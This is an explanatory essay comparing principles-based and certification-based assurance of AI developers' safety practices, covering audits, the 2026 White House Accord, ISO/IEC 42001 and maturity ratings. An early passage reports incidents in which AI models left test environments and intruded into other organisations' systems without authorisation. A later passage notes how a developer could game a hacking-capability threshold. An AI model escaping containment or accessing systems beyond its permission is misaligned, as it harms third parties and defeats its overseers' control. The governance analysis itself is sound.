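# Principles-based and certification-based assurance of AI developers' safety practices

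## What principles-based and certification-based assurance are

Principles-based assurance and certification-based assurance are two ways for a firm to show outsiders that its safety practices are sound. In principles-based assurance, a firm adopts general principles, such as a duty to study the hazards of its products and tell the public about them, and the firm or somebody else judges how far it has put them into practice. In certification-based assurance, an outside body audits the firm against written requirements and grants a certificate, which it can later suspend or withdraw. Both are older than the AI industry. Chemical manufacturers have had a programme of principles, Responsible Care, since the 1980s, and firms in many trades hold certificates for quality or information security management.

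AI developers now face the same choice. Several publish policies on the dangerous capabilities they test for, and in September 2026 six AI companies promised in an agreement with the US president to bring in outside auditors. Audits vary in what the auditor compares the firm with and who can read the result, among other things, and their value depends on these details.

### The basic terms

Developer D is an invented company that trains large AI models, employs 3,000 people on three sites, and has promised to test every new model for hacking ability before anyone in the company uses it. The promise is in D's frontier safety framework, a published policy in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The research organisation METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*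 (2025) reports that developers typically evaluate models before deployment, during training and after deployment. Because "deployment" can mean either release to the public or first use by the developer's own staff, D's promise specifies that testing comes before internal use.

Real developers have had to take a position on the same point. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) draws on the nonprofit's questions to AI companies, with possible answers ranging from no formal requirements for internal use to the same effort as for an external release. OpenAI stated there that models which reach its "Critical" level of capability, or look likely to, need extra safeguards during development whether or not it ever releases them, and that it had no such model at the time. This commitment is narrower than D's because it applies only above a high threshold. Concern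 about unreleased models has a basis in real incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own. Even D's promise might not have prevented these incidents, because they began during testing.

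Assurance is evidence and judgement, offered to people outside a firm, that its claims about its practices are true. D's promise is a claim, and so is a press release saying that D kept it. For assurance, a customer or regulator also needs evidence, such as the dates of the tests and the dates on which employees first had access to each model, and a competent person's judgement that the records are complete. Company directors also use the word for what their own staff can tell them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to give someone the job of assuring the board that the firm manages systemic risks adequately. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines how a team of internal auditors might do that job. Such a team can find a great deal, and an outside assessor may build on its work, but D's customers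 would not normally see its reports.

A management system consists of the policies, roles, procedures, records and reviews by which an organisation controls something such as safety. D's system might include a written rule that no model goes onto the internal servers before its hacking test, a named manager who can refuse access, instructions for running the test, a log of results, and a yearly meeting at which managers look at late or missed tests and change the procedure. The test itself is separate from the management system, so an excellent system could ensure that the test takes place on time even if the test is poor.

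An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against stated criteria. D's auditor would read the rule, pick a sample of recent models, ask for the log entries and interview the engineers who ran the tests. Where the evidence shows that D has not met a requirement, the auditor records a nonconformity. All of this happens within a scope, meaning the products, sites and activities that the audit covers. If the scope takes in only D's headquarters, and the other two sites train the models, then a clean report is accurate and nearly worthless. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns of exactly this, that customers may take limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. (Desai runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.)

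In a maturity assessment, the assessor rates how developed a practice is, on a scale from absent to established and regularly improved. D might be rated in the middle because its sites run the hacking test on most models, but by habit and each in its own way. There is no pass mark. D learns where it is weak, and outsiders who see the rating learn roughly how developed D's practice is, though perhaps not whether anyone tested the particular model they are about to buy.

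A certification body audits D against a standard and either issues a certificate or does not. The need for a standard has shaped the order in which industries develop their schemes. For *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), the CDEI, a UK government body for data and AI policy, spoke to experts in fields that included aerospace, nuclear safety, medical devices and cybersecurity. In these fields, certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to mature, after principles, standards and methods for checking conformity. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, was still going through approval when the CDEI wrote. On this evidence, principles-based and certification-based assurance are partly stages of one development, and an industry that has only principles may be young, though its principles will not necessarily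 lead to certification.

Accreditation is a higher body's formal recognition that a certification body, such as the one that certifies D, is competent and impartial. It is easy to confuse with certification because both involve an outside body and a formal document. Without accreditation, a customer who knows nothing about the certification body has little reason to trust its certificates more than D's own word.

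### Two choices inside each model

A scheme's designers could choose between principles and requirements separately from choosing between ratings and certificates. People tend to discuss principles together with ratings, and requirements together with certificates.

One decision is how specific to make the criteria. A criterion can be a general principle, such as "The developer manages dangerous capabilities responsibly", in which case two sensible people who had seen all of D's records could disagree about whether D meets it. It can also be a fixed requirement, such as "The developer records the result of a hacking test for each model before it gives any employee access", which a single log entry in the wrong order is enough to show D has broken. The other decision is whether the assessor gives the verdict as a position on a scale or as a pass or fail. In principle, either kind of criterion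 can be used with either kind of verdict.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) is an example of a rating based on broad criteria. The institute graded AI companies on the American university scale, from A+ (4.3) to F (0), and the highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+. The reasons for that grade included trials of biological risk with human participants, a policy of not training on user data, alignment research, and the company's legal form as a public benefit corporation. Few checklists would cover all of these. But because the criteria are so broad, a developer cannot easily predict what would raise its grade or prove that the grade is wrong.

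| | Rating on a scale | Pass or fail, with a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| **General principles** | The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute | Responsible Care in the United States, since its members have had to obtain certification |
| **Fixed requirements** | New York City's restaurant grades, for which inspectors add up points for breaches of the health code | AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents |

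The top right cell is the most awkward of the four combinations, because an auditor cannot pass or fail a firm on a principle as it stands. Somebody first has to turn the principle into requirements, and in practice these are mostly requirements on the management system. The columns can also overlap. For example, a buyer who accepts only suppliers at level three or above is using a maturity scale as a pass/fail test.

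A certificate for a management system belongs in the bottom row only with a reservation. Standards for these systems, including ISO/IEC 42001, set requirements for how a firm manages risk but leave it wide freedom to choose its own controls, the safeguards that keep a risk down. Suppose D must assess the risks of its models, select controls to deal with them, give someone responsibility and keep records. An auditor can check each of these things strictly and find no nonconformity. Yet D may still largely decide for itself whether to have a hacking test at all, and whether the test it uses would detect a model that can hack. The requirements are fixed, but they leave the effect on safety nearly as open as a principle would. Anyone who relies on a certificate therefore has to find out whether its requirements apply to the controls themselves or only to how the firm manages risk.

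### Five points at which a scheme can hold a firm to account

Whichever cell a scheme occupies, it can hold a firm to account at five points: criteria, assessment, assessor, publication and sanction.

Criteria matter because D's promise is imprecise. If nobody has defined "new model", D can treat a retrained version of last month's model as an old one and skip the test without breaking its word. Assessment means comparing what D does with the criteria, and it can be more or less thorough. D could be judged "compliant" after filling in a questionnaire about itself or after a fortnight of log sampling at all three sites. It also matters who chose the assessor, who pays them, what else they sell to D, and whether they know enough about hacking to recognise a bad test.

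Publication determines who learns the result. D's board may get a full report listing every nonconformity, while customers see only a logo on a website. Sanction is what happens if D falls short, which might be an uncomfortable meeting, a lower grade, or the loss of a certificate that D's contracts depend on.

Strength at one point does not reliably make up for weakness at another. Strict criteria and a first-rate assessor change little if D can ignore a bad report and keep it private. Some substitution is possible, though. Published findings can hurt a firm that faces no formal penalty, because customers and journalists read them, and a confidential report may be enough to make a conscientious board act. Certification has an advantage at the point of sanction because a certificate can be withdrawn. Ratings can do better on publication because a detailed rating shows where a firm is weak,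 whereas two firms may hold identical certificates even if one passed comfortably and the other barely passed.

### The White House Accord

The five points are of immediate use for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the accord's text, which fills a single page apart from the signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX and appears under that name in later announcements. The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists others who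 came to the White House but did not sign, including the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon.

The signatories committed themselves to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
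2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and sees to it that the company deals with what they find.

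The arrangement is familiar from banking and other regulated industries, as the National Law Review observed. It rests on the idea that management should not be the only judge of whether its own controls work. Unlike in those industries, the arrangement has no law behind it. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, carries no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance and sets up no government certification. The signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

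Some state legislators are already further along. Illinois has passed a law on safety audits, and California has created a process for validating AI auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares the agreement with these newer laws and with the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from a similar group of companies in 2023.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment about the board is weaker. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the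 companies "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. All of this is still voluntary, and Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The order of the deadlines is odd, because each company hires its auditor up to a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably audit against. A company might sensibly ask its new auditor to help write the standards, but the auditor would then be judging its own work. Desai gives this as a reason to doubt an assessor's objectivity, using the case of a firm that reviews controls it helped to design.

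Under the Accord, the external auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", but the developer decides what the controls are and what they are intended to do. Had D signed, it could have drawn up a short list of modest controls, with no hacking test for models in internal use, and an honest auditor could have confirmed that every control on the list worked. A firm with a certified management system also chooses its own controls, but the certificate's standard requires it to follow a defined process in choosing them. It is also unclear which risks the Accord's controls must cover. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* separates risks at the level of the model, such as dangerous capabilities and invalid evaluations, from risks at the level of the surrounding system, such as weak access controls and logging. A company could read its duties under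 the Accord as covering mainly one or the other. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which might eventually produce common criteria. Crowell & Moring caution that such cooperation may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

The Accord belongs in the table's row for general principles but in neither column, because its text does not specify whether an auditor should produce a grade, a pass or fail, or only a description. It contains no rules on testing methods or the scope of an assessment. Desai thinks two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour, and nothing in the text contradicts this.

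Each company chooses its own auditor, and the Accord neither defines independence nor sets minimum qualifications. Commentators disagree about whether these omissions are a fault. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts them as a strength, since the arrangement avoids the usual problems of government licensing and still puts a developer's claims before a specialist. The National Law Review calls the omissions understandable in a short voluntary document, but also the document's principal weakness. It accepts that an auditor chosen and paid by the company can do a meaningful review, provided that there are safeguards around the auditor's independence and the scope of the work. The underlying dispute is over whether auditors can establish a reputation for honesty quickly enough, without a licence or accreditation, in a market that starts with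 six prominent customers.

Reports under the Accord go to the board committee, and companies do not have to publish them. The public may therefore have only the companies' own statements that they passed, which is close to the situation assurance is supposed to improve. The committee must ensure that the company fixes any problems, but the Accord does not specify what the committee must do, or how quickly, when an auditor reports a serious one.

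The Accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a date or ignores its auditor. The Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, might act against a company that breaks a public promise. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the December dates. The FTC would need a definite promise and evidence that the company broke it. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls don't work as intended than that it never hired the external auditor it claimed to have hired, especially when the report that would show the controls' failure is confidential.

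## Writing criteria that an assessor can test

D's promise to test every new model for hacking ability before anyone in the company uses it sounds definite, but an assessor could not do much with it. It leaves open what counts as a new model, which test D must run, and what D must do if the model turns out to be good at hacking. Read literally, D cannot even keep it, because the people who run the test are employees and have to use the model. Somebody has to rewrite the promise as a criterion, and there are at least four ways to do so (the test suite and the numbers are as invented as D is):

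1. As a principle: "The developer keeps the risk from its models' hacking abilities at an acceptable level."
2. As a process requirement: "The developer has a written procedure for assessing the hacking ability of new models before internal use, names the person responsible, records each assessment and reviews the procedure every year."
3. As a specific control: "The access system blocks all staff outside the testing team from a model until the results of test suite T are on file. Any further training makes a model a new model."
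4. As a performance threshold: "Nobody outside the testing team may use a model that completes more than 20 of the 100 tasks in test suite T."

### Four versions of the promise

It is hardest to catch D breaking the principle. An assessor would have to establish what level of risk is acceptable and then show that D had exceeded it. Unless a model has broken into something, the evidence will be indirect, such as a warning from D's own engineers that managers ignored. D could appear to comply by publishing a policy and appointing a head of safety. But D cannot avoid the principle on a technicality, because it still applies if a model can hack in a way that no existing test covers.

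The process requirement gives the assessor documents to look for. A missing procedure, a model on the internal servers with no assessment on record, or a year without a review would each show a failure. But D's paperwork could be in order even if its procedure were for an engineer to ask the model three questions about passwords, record "no concern" and sign the form.

An assessor can detect a breach of the specific control from timestamps. One login by a member of the sales team before the results were on file is enough to establish a breach, and D could dispute little. D could still comply in form while running suite T carelessly, or while using it for years after models have outgrown it. Like D's original promise, the control also doesn't require D to act on the results. If the tests showed that a model could hack into a bank, D could file the results and give all 3,000 staff access the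 same afternoon.

The performance threshold fixes that problem. Evidence of failure would be a score above 20 for a model that staff already use, or a much higher score than D's when someone else repeats the test. D could most easily get around the threshold by giving the model fewer attempts and weaker tools, which would lower the score without changing the model. D could also train the model to refuse hacking tasks. The model would then score close to zero until a user found a way past the refusals.

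None of these versions will stop a developer determined to comply only in form, but the specific ones produce better evidence of what it did. If D has to record the settings it used for suite T, a second tester can repeat the test and spot the weak tools. The tester would have no test to repeat if D only had to state that it judged the risk acceptable.

### Principles versus rules

Regulators in other fields have long had to choose between broadly worded principles and narrowly worded rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this debate to advanced AI and explains the difference with a speed limit. A rule forbids driving at more than 70 miles per hour on a motorway, while a principle requires drivers to keep to a reasonable speed. Drivers know beforehand what the rule allows, and a camera can check whether they comply. But a driver doing 69 in thick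 fog complies with the rule while almost certainly breaking the principle.

The main arguments for rules are certainty and ease of enforcement. Firms know what they have to do, compliance takes little work to check, and the assessor treats all firms alike. Whoever writes a rule is also responsible for whether following it improves safety. But the writer has to know what safe behaviour is, and in a new field perhaps nobody does. A rule that was right at first can also go out of date. Firms may follow rules without regard to their purpose, or look for loopholes. Schuett and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars emitted less pollution in tests than on the road.

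Principles stay applicable longer than specific rules do. They leave the choice of method to the developers, who usually know most about the methods and then have a reason to look for better ones. But the assessor has to decide case by case, which costs more and risks more arbitrary results, and a bold firm may do too little while a cautious one does more than it needs to. It can also be unclear who is accountable. If a rule requires suite T and the suite fails to reveal that a model can hack, D can blame whoever wrote the rule. Under the principle, D chose the test and ought to answer for that choice, but somebody first has to show that it was a bad one.

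Schuett and colleagues treat principles and rules as the ends of a spectrum and choose a point on it for each requirement. A requirement can be more specific when the risk is better understood, when it is clearer which behaviour reduces that risk, and when firms have a greater need for legal certainty. Firms' incentives also matter, but they complicate the choice. Letting a developer that profits from cutting corners interpret a principle is risky, but such a developer is also the most likely to game a rule. Schuett and colleagues concede that they do not know which consideration should carry more weight.

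They describe three wordings for tests of dangerous capabilities. The most abstract requires companies to use adequate methods to test the properties of their systems. A somewhat more specific wording names model evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), the kinds of capability to test for, the involvement of independent third parties, and the use of the results in deployment decisions. The most specific prescribes a detailed testing regime. Writing in 2024, they preferred fairly abstract wording, even in voluntary standards, because testing still depended more on skill than on established methods. Testers have to draw out everything a model can do, using better prompts, tools and extra training, and the best way to do this differs between models, which gives the developer's own staff an advantage. They would be much more specific about what developers must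 report to governments, since it is fairly clear which categories of information are relevant and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it.

Their overall recommendation is to start with mandatory principles, have regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them, build up the regulators' expertise, and probably move towards rules as good practice emerges. They list seven assumptions behind it:

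- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators can nevertheless judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

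They think rules might be preferable if adequate safety measures existed that policymakers could write down, if outsiders such as universities could improve those measures about as well as developers can, and if legal certainty were a key aim. They do not expect every field to move from principles to rules. The American nuclear regulator began with detailed rules and started moving towards principles in the 1990s, because the rules had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island and still seemed too burdensome. But that regulator started out knowing more than the industry did, and no AI regulator has that advantage.

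The argument is about law, and it is weaker when applied to a voluntary scheme. Schuett and colleagues can accept broad principles because they also want a regulator with the power to investigate developers and correct them. An assessor whom D hires can usually do neither. A voluntary scheme with broad principles and a weak assessor therefore adopts only the part of the recommendation that developers find comfortable.

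### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023, consists mostly of process requirements. The Art of Service's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* summarises the subjects of clauses 4 to 10, which contain these requirements. Under clause 4, the firm establishes its context and its role, such as developer or user of AI. Clause 5 covers leadership and the firm's AI policy, clause 6 covers planning, clause 7 covers support, such as competent staff and proper documents, and clause 8 covers operation. Under clause 9, the firm checks its performance through monitoring, internal audits and management reviews, and under clause 10 it corrects nonconformities and keeps improving its AI management system.

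D's hacking test would fall under clause 6 of the standard, which Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements* explains part by part. In the AI risk assessment (6.1.2), D identifies what could go wrong, how serious and how likely it is, and which risks need action. In risk treatment (6.1.3), it chooses controls, compares them with the list in Annex A, adds any that are missing and gets management's approval. In the AI system impact assessment (6.1.4), it considers how its systems could affect people and society, through misuse as well as use. Having to do this last assessment separately makes it harder for D to consider only the harm to itself. For example, if a model got out of D's network and damaged a hospital's records, D would face embarrassment and legal costs, but the harm to the hospital might be much worse.

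Annex A contains 38 controls under nine objectives. According to RiskProfs' *iso 42001 annex a controls list*, the controls cover AI policies, responsibilities, resources, impact assessments, system development, data, transparency, responsible use and relations with third parties. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* describes other annexes, which offer guidance on implementing the controls and examples of risk sources. A firm does not have to adopt every control, but it must write a statement of applicability that justifies including or excluding each one, as Mohandas explains in a blog post on the annex. The firm bases this statement on the results of its risk assessment, according to the compliance company Hyperproof, so an auditor should be able to trace each reason back to a risk that the firm did or did not find.

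Suppose D's risk assessment finds that a new model might attack D's own network, and D adopts the hacking test as a control. The auditor then has a criterion in D's own words and can look for models that were not tested. If D instead rates the risk as low because only trained staff use new models, and so does not adopt the test, the auditor cannot object simply that the test is missing. The auditor could still object that the rating contradicts D's incident log or that D never recorded its reasons. Anyone who wants to know how much a certificate assures therefore needs the statement of applicability, which shows which controls the firm has committed to and which it has justified leaving out.

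### How frontier safety frameworks compare

Frontier safety frameworks contain much of what ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to the firm. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international risk management standards, mainly ISO 31000, which is for organisations of any kind, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI. The paper does not examine ISO/IEC 42001 in detail because it governs how an organisation runs its processes in general, but that standard's clauses on risk follow similar steps.

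| | Risk management standards | Frontier safety frameworks in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Which risks to consider** | A procedure for finding them, with no fixed list | Mostly a fixed list, such as help with biological weapons or hacking |
| **How much risk is too much** | Criteria based on the likelihood and severity of harm | Capability thresholds, often in the form of a scenario to avoid |
| **How to analyse a risk** | Several techniques, including a check on whether existing controls work | Mainly tests of the model |
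| **What to do about it** | A justified choice of measures, then a judgement on the risk that remains | Particular safeguards, or a decision such as "do not release" |
| **Who is responsible** | Top management, with a separate body to oversee it | A named officer or group, which varies by company |

In some respects, a framework would be easier for an assessor to test than a standard. Anthropic, for instance, attaches a defined set of safeguards to each of its safety levels, so an assessor can check whether they are in place. Some frameworks also provide for serious incident reporting and third-party stress tests, which general risk management standards rarely cover. D's promise is typical of frameworks in that it specifies both the danger and when to test for it.

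The frameworks are weaker at giving reasons. Developers seldom explain why they set a threshold where they did, or how a test result translates into a likelihood of harm. In aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, and an assessor can compare evidence with that figure. If the threshold is a description of a catastrophic attack, the assessor has to judge whether the test results come close to that description. Several developers also call their risk assessment "holistic" without making clear what this involves, so an auditor would probably struggle to record a nonconformity against it.

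Ziosi and colleagues want future standards to combine the strengths of both. D would keep the hacking test from its framework and add what the standards call for: a justification for the threshold, an account of how scores relate to real attacks, enough staff and money for the person in charge, and a new assessment once safeguards are in place.

### Who should write the fastest-changing requirements

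ISO/IEC 42001 does not name a hacking test, and Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, advise against creating an international standard that does. They interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and concluded that bodies such as ISO should keep to well-established questions, such as how a firm organises its risk management, and leave "leading-edge" technical ones to faster institutions. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months and needs consensus, which is difficult where the experts have not reached one themselves. ISO and IEC have faster procedures, but these are still slow compared with AI development, and because they involve less scrutiny, they give companies more opportunity to shape the result.

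Roberts and Ziosi propose that a standard contain the general rules and processes, while an industry consortium or a government's AI safety institute writes the detailed technical specifications. For D, the standard could require a hacking test "according to the current specification". Testers could then replace suite T without reopening the standard. Consortia and safety institutes work faster than standards bodies but also more closely with AI companies, so D and its competitors might have a large say in the test they have to pass.

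The interviews were about fairness in language models, where part of the difficulty is that countries disagree about what is fair. Whether a model can break into a server depends much less on values, so consensus on hacking tests should be easier to reach. The objection about speed still applies fully to hacking tests. Some interviewees extended it to certificates, since a certificate for a model that keeps changing may lose its value soon after it is issued. They thought it might be better to certify the organisation.

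### What nobody yet knows how to specify

Some requirements would be hard to write even if an institution could publish them overnight. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists unsolved problems at each stage of risk management, several of which affect D's threshold. A capability score is only a proxy for risk, because the same model is more dangerous when there are many attackers and defences are weak. Testers may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have, so the score can be too low even when nobody is trying to cheat. Small differences in the wording of a prompt can also change the results. If a second tester gets 27 where D got 18, D may still have reported its result honestly.

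The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with part of this by requiring a safety margin. If D thinks a model becomes dangerous at 20 tasks, D might close access at 12 to allow for weak testing, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. Developers often leave such a margin out of their frameworks.

A relative criterion does not remove the need for a limit on total danger. Such a criterion might require D to show only that a new model adds little to the danger from models already in use. Every developer could meet it with every new model while the total danger kept growing, a pattern that Ziosi and colleagues compare to boiling a frog.

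The 2026 survey also sorts the problems by kind. There is no scientific consensus on how to keep capability tests valid and repeatable as models improve. The use of test scores in decisions about risk is a different kind of problem, because it fits badly with established risk management. Ziosi and colleagues class decisions about internal use as a third kind, a failure of implementation, which means that people broadly agree on what should happen but it does not happen. Outsiders know little about how developers decide to let their own staff use a model, and some researchers suspect that internal rules for this are largely absent. A scheme could therefore firmly require the order of events in D's promise now, with testing before access, but it would be premature to set firm requirements for the content of the test.

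### Whether anyone can enforce a vague criterion

The objection to this caution is that a criterion nobody can fail is worthless. If D must use "adequate methods" and experts disagree about which methods are adequate, D can probably find an expert who approves of its own. Schuett and colleagues accept much of this objection, since they list difficult verification and costly enforcement among the disadvantages of principles. Desai criticises the White House Accord on similar grounds, because two developers could meet the same commitment with very different rigour.

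Vague criteria can still be enforceable, especially if the firm has to show that it meets them. Schuett and colleagues mention British financial services law, which requires firms to show that they have built their business around treating customers fairly, and "fairly" is no more exact than "adequate". A scheme for AI developers could put the burden of proof on the developer in the same way by requiring a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The assessor would then only have to find a step in D's argument that the evidence does not support, rather than prove that D's test was inadequate. Schuett and colleagues suggest safety cases for this kind of oversight. Ziosi and colleagues are more doubtful in the 2026 survey, because safety cases come from mature technologies, cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, and may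 create a false sense of safety. The assessor would also need to know enough about hacking to see which step is weak.

A workable criterion for D would probably mix all four versions. The definition of a new model, the order of testing and access, and the duty to record the test's settings can be fixed requirements, and any breach would be a nonconformity. The choice of test suite can go into a specification that testers revise every few months. D would set its own threshold, with a safety margin, and defend it in writing. Competent assessors may disagree about whether that defence is good, so they can express their judgement more honestly as a point on a scale than as a pass or a fail.

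## Rating a developer's maturity against principles

A maturity assessment is the usual way to put such a judgement on a scale. Other industries used the method long before AI developers did. Maturity models describe the stages that organisations typically go through as they get better at something. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024) traces these models in technology management back to the 1980s, with forerunners in the 1960s.

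### From a principle to a score

Suppose a developer has adopted the principle that it keeps the risk from its models' hacking abilities at an acceptable level, and an assessor has to rate how far the developer has put this into practice. The assessor first chooses which practices to rate, such as testing models' hacking abilities before internal use, training staff in security, responding to incidents, and reporting test results to the public. This choice partly determines the rating. If the developer draws up the list, it can leave out whatever it does badly, or split something it does well into three practices and collect three high scores.

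Next comes a description of each level in words. For the hacking test, the levels might be:

1. Nobody tests models before staff use them, except when an engineer happens to think of it.
2. One site tests its models regularly and the others do not.
3. All three sites test most models, but by habit and each in its own way.
4. A written procedure applies everywhere, the access system blocks untested models, and the past year's records show no exceptions.
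5. D also reviews the test every six months and can point to changes it has made as a result.

Two assessors could mean different things by labels such as "good" and "very good", so each level needs something an assessor can look for. Level 5 requires actual changes because otherwise D could qualify by reviewing the test and deciding that it was fine. The scheme also needs a rule for mixed cases, such as a site that blocks untested models but has no written procedure. The usual rule gives D the highest level whose conditions it meets in full.

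The assessor then gathers evidence. D's written procedure proves only that D has a procedure. To place D at level 4, the assessor also needs the test dates and access logs for the same models. The assessor should choose which models to examine, since D would be tempted to offer the ones that went well. Interviews can help explain gaps in the records.

At least two assessors should score D separately and write down their scores before discussing them, so that the scheme can measure how far they agree. One measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement between assessors to the disagreement expected by chance. It equals 1 when they always agree and is close to 0 when they agree about as much as they would by chance. A low value often means that the level descriptions are too vague. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*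 (2026) recommends reporting alpha or a similar statistic because such ratings are subjective. Its own panel scored vendors from 1 to 10, but nobody kept the individual scores, so the study could not calculate such a statistic.

### Averages and minimum rules

Suppose the assessors give D a 5 for public reporting, a 5 for staff training, a 4 for incident response and a 1 for the hacking test. The average is 3.75 out of 5, which most readers would take to mean that D is fairly careful. They would not guess that D lets its staff use models that nobody has tested for hacking, which is the one thing it promised not to do.

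The average also gives D the same credit for raising incident response from 4 to 5 as for raising the hacking test from 1 to 2. Either would bring the average up to 4, and the easier of the two may well be the less useful. Weights help only somewhat. If the hacking test counts for half of the total and the other three practices share the rest equally, D still gets 2.83. A more basic problem is that the levels only give an order. The step from 1 to 2 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5, but an average treats them as equal.

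Under a minimum rule, the overall rating is the lowest score, so D gets a 1 and can improve it only by starting to test. But a company with a 1 for all four practices would get the same rating as D, and a single mistaken score could badly distort an otherwise sound rating. The rule makes most sense for practices that cannot substitute for one another. Training its staff well, for example, does not make D's untested model any less able to hack. But if D had two ways of detecting the same intrusion, a weakness in one would matter less, and an average would be fairer. A compromise is to average the scores but cap the overall rating at 2 while any essential practice has a score of 1.

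Averages hide failures in real ratings as well. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) scores how AI companies make decisions about risk. Anthropic received 25% for naming people responsible for each risk, 0% for having a management-level risk committee that meets regularly, 75% for its rules on whether to go ahead, and 75% for its incident procedures. With equal weights, these scores average 44%, which doesn't reveal the 0% for the committee.

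The assessor should therefore report every score next to the overall rating, along with the scope, the dates and the evidence. The assessor then has to repeat the assessment regularly, because a new model or a reorganisation can make a rating obsolete within months. Ratings can be compared over time only if the practices assessed, the level descriptions and the kind of evidence stay the same. The French nonprofit SaferAI, whose evaluation of AI developers is discussed below, changed its method after its first rating. That rating, which *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes, gave grades out of 5 and drew on all kinds of public documents. The later ones use percentages and look only at safety frameworks, so a difference between the first and the later ratings may not reflect any change in the developer.

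### Self-rating, peer rating and outside rating

D could rate itself, as American chemical manufacturers did on a six-point scale under Responsible Care. This is cheap, and D's engineers know about problems that a visiting assessor wouldn't find in a week. But the people scoring a practice often run it themselves, and their managers may want a good score to show customers. Self-rating works best when nobody outside D sees the result, but then it can't give outsiders any assurance.

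Peer raters come from other firms in the same industry, as when nuclear plant operators assess one another. Engineers from a rival developer would probably spot a weak hacking test faster than an auditor trained in accounting. But they would also see D's secrets, and they might go easy on D if its engineers were due to rate them next year. An outside rater has less reason to be lenient, unless D is paying for the rating, but often has less access to D's work and may know less about the field.

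The clearest sign that D has inflated its self-ratings is a gap between its own score and an outsider's score for the same practice in the same months. Other signs are scores that rise just before a deadline with no new records behind them, scores that cluster just above the level a customer demands, and a serious incident in an area that D had rated 5. Very uniform scores are also suspicious. According to *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, very high consistency across unrelated dimensions points to a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences every score. If D gives itself a 5 for staff training, incident response and everything else, either D is excellent in every area or somebody rushed the form, and an assessor could tell which from the access logs.

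### A maturity model for pipelines

Pipeline operators in North America can rate themselves and also have outsiders rate them. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the trade association of the US oil and gas industry, published Recommended Practice 1173, *Pipeline Safety Management Systems*, in 2015. The standard's ten elements are leadership, stakeholder engagement, risk management, operational controls, incident investigation, safety assurance, management review, emergency preparedness, training, and record keeping. *Implementing API RP 1173, Pipeline Safety Management Systems* explains how an operator uses a planning tool from the industry's trade groups to compare its existing system with the standard and plan how to close the gaps. An operator can also have API's assessors visit.

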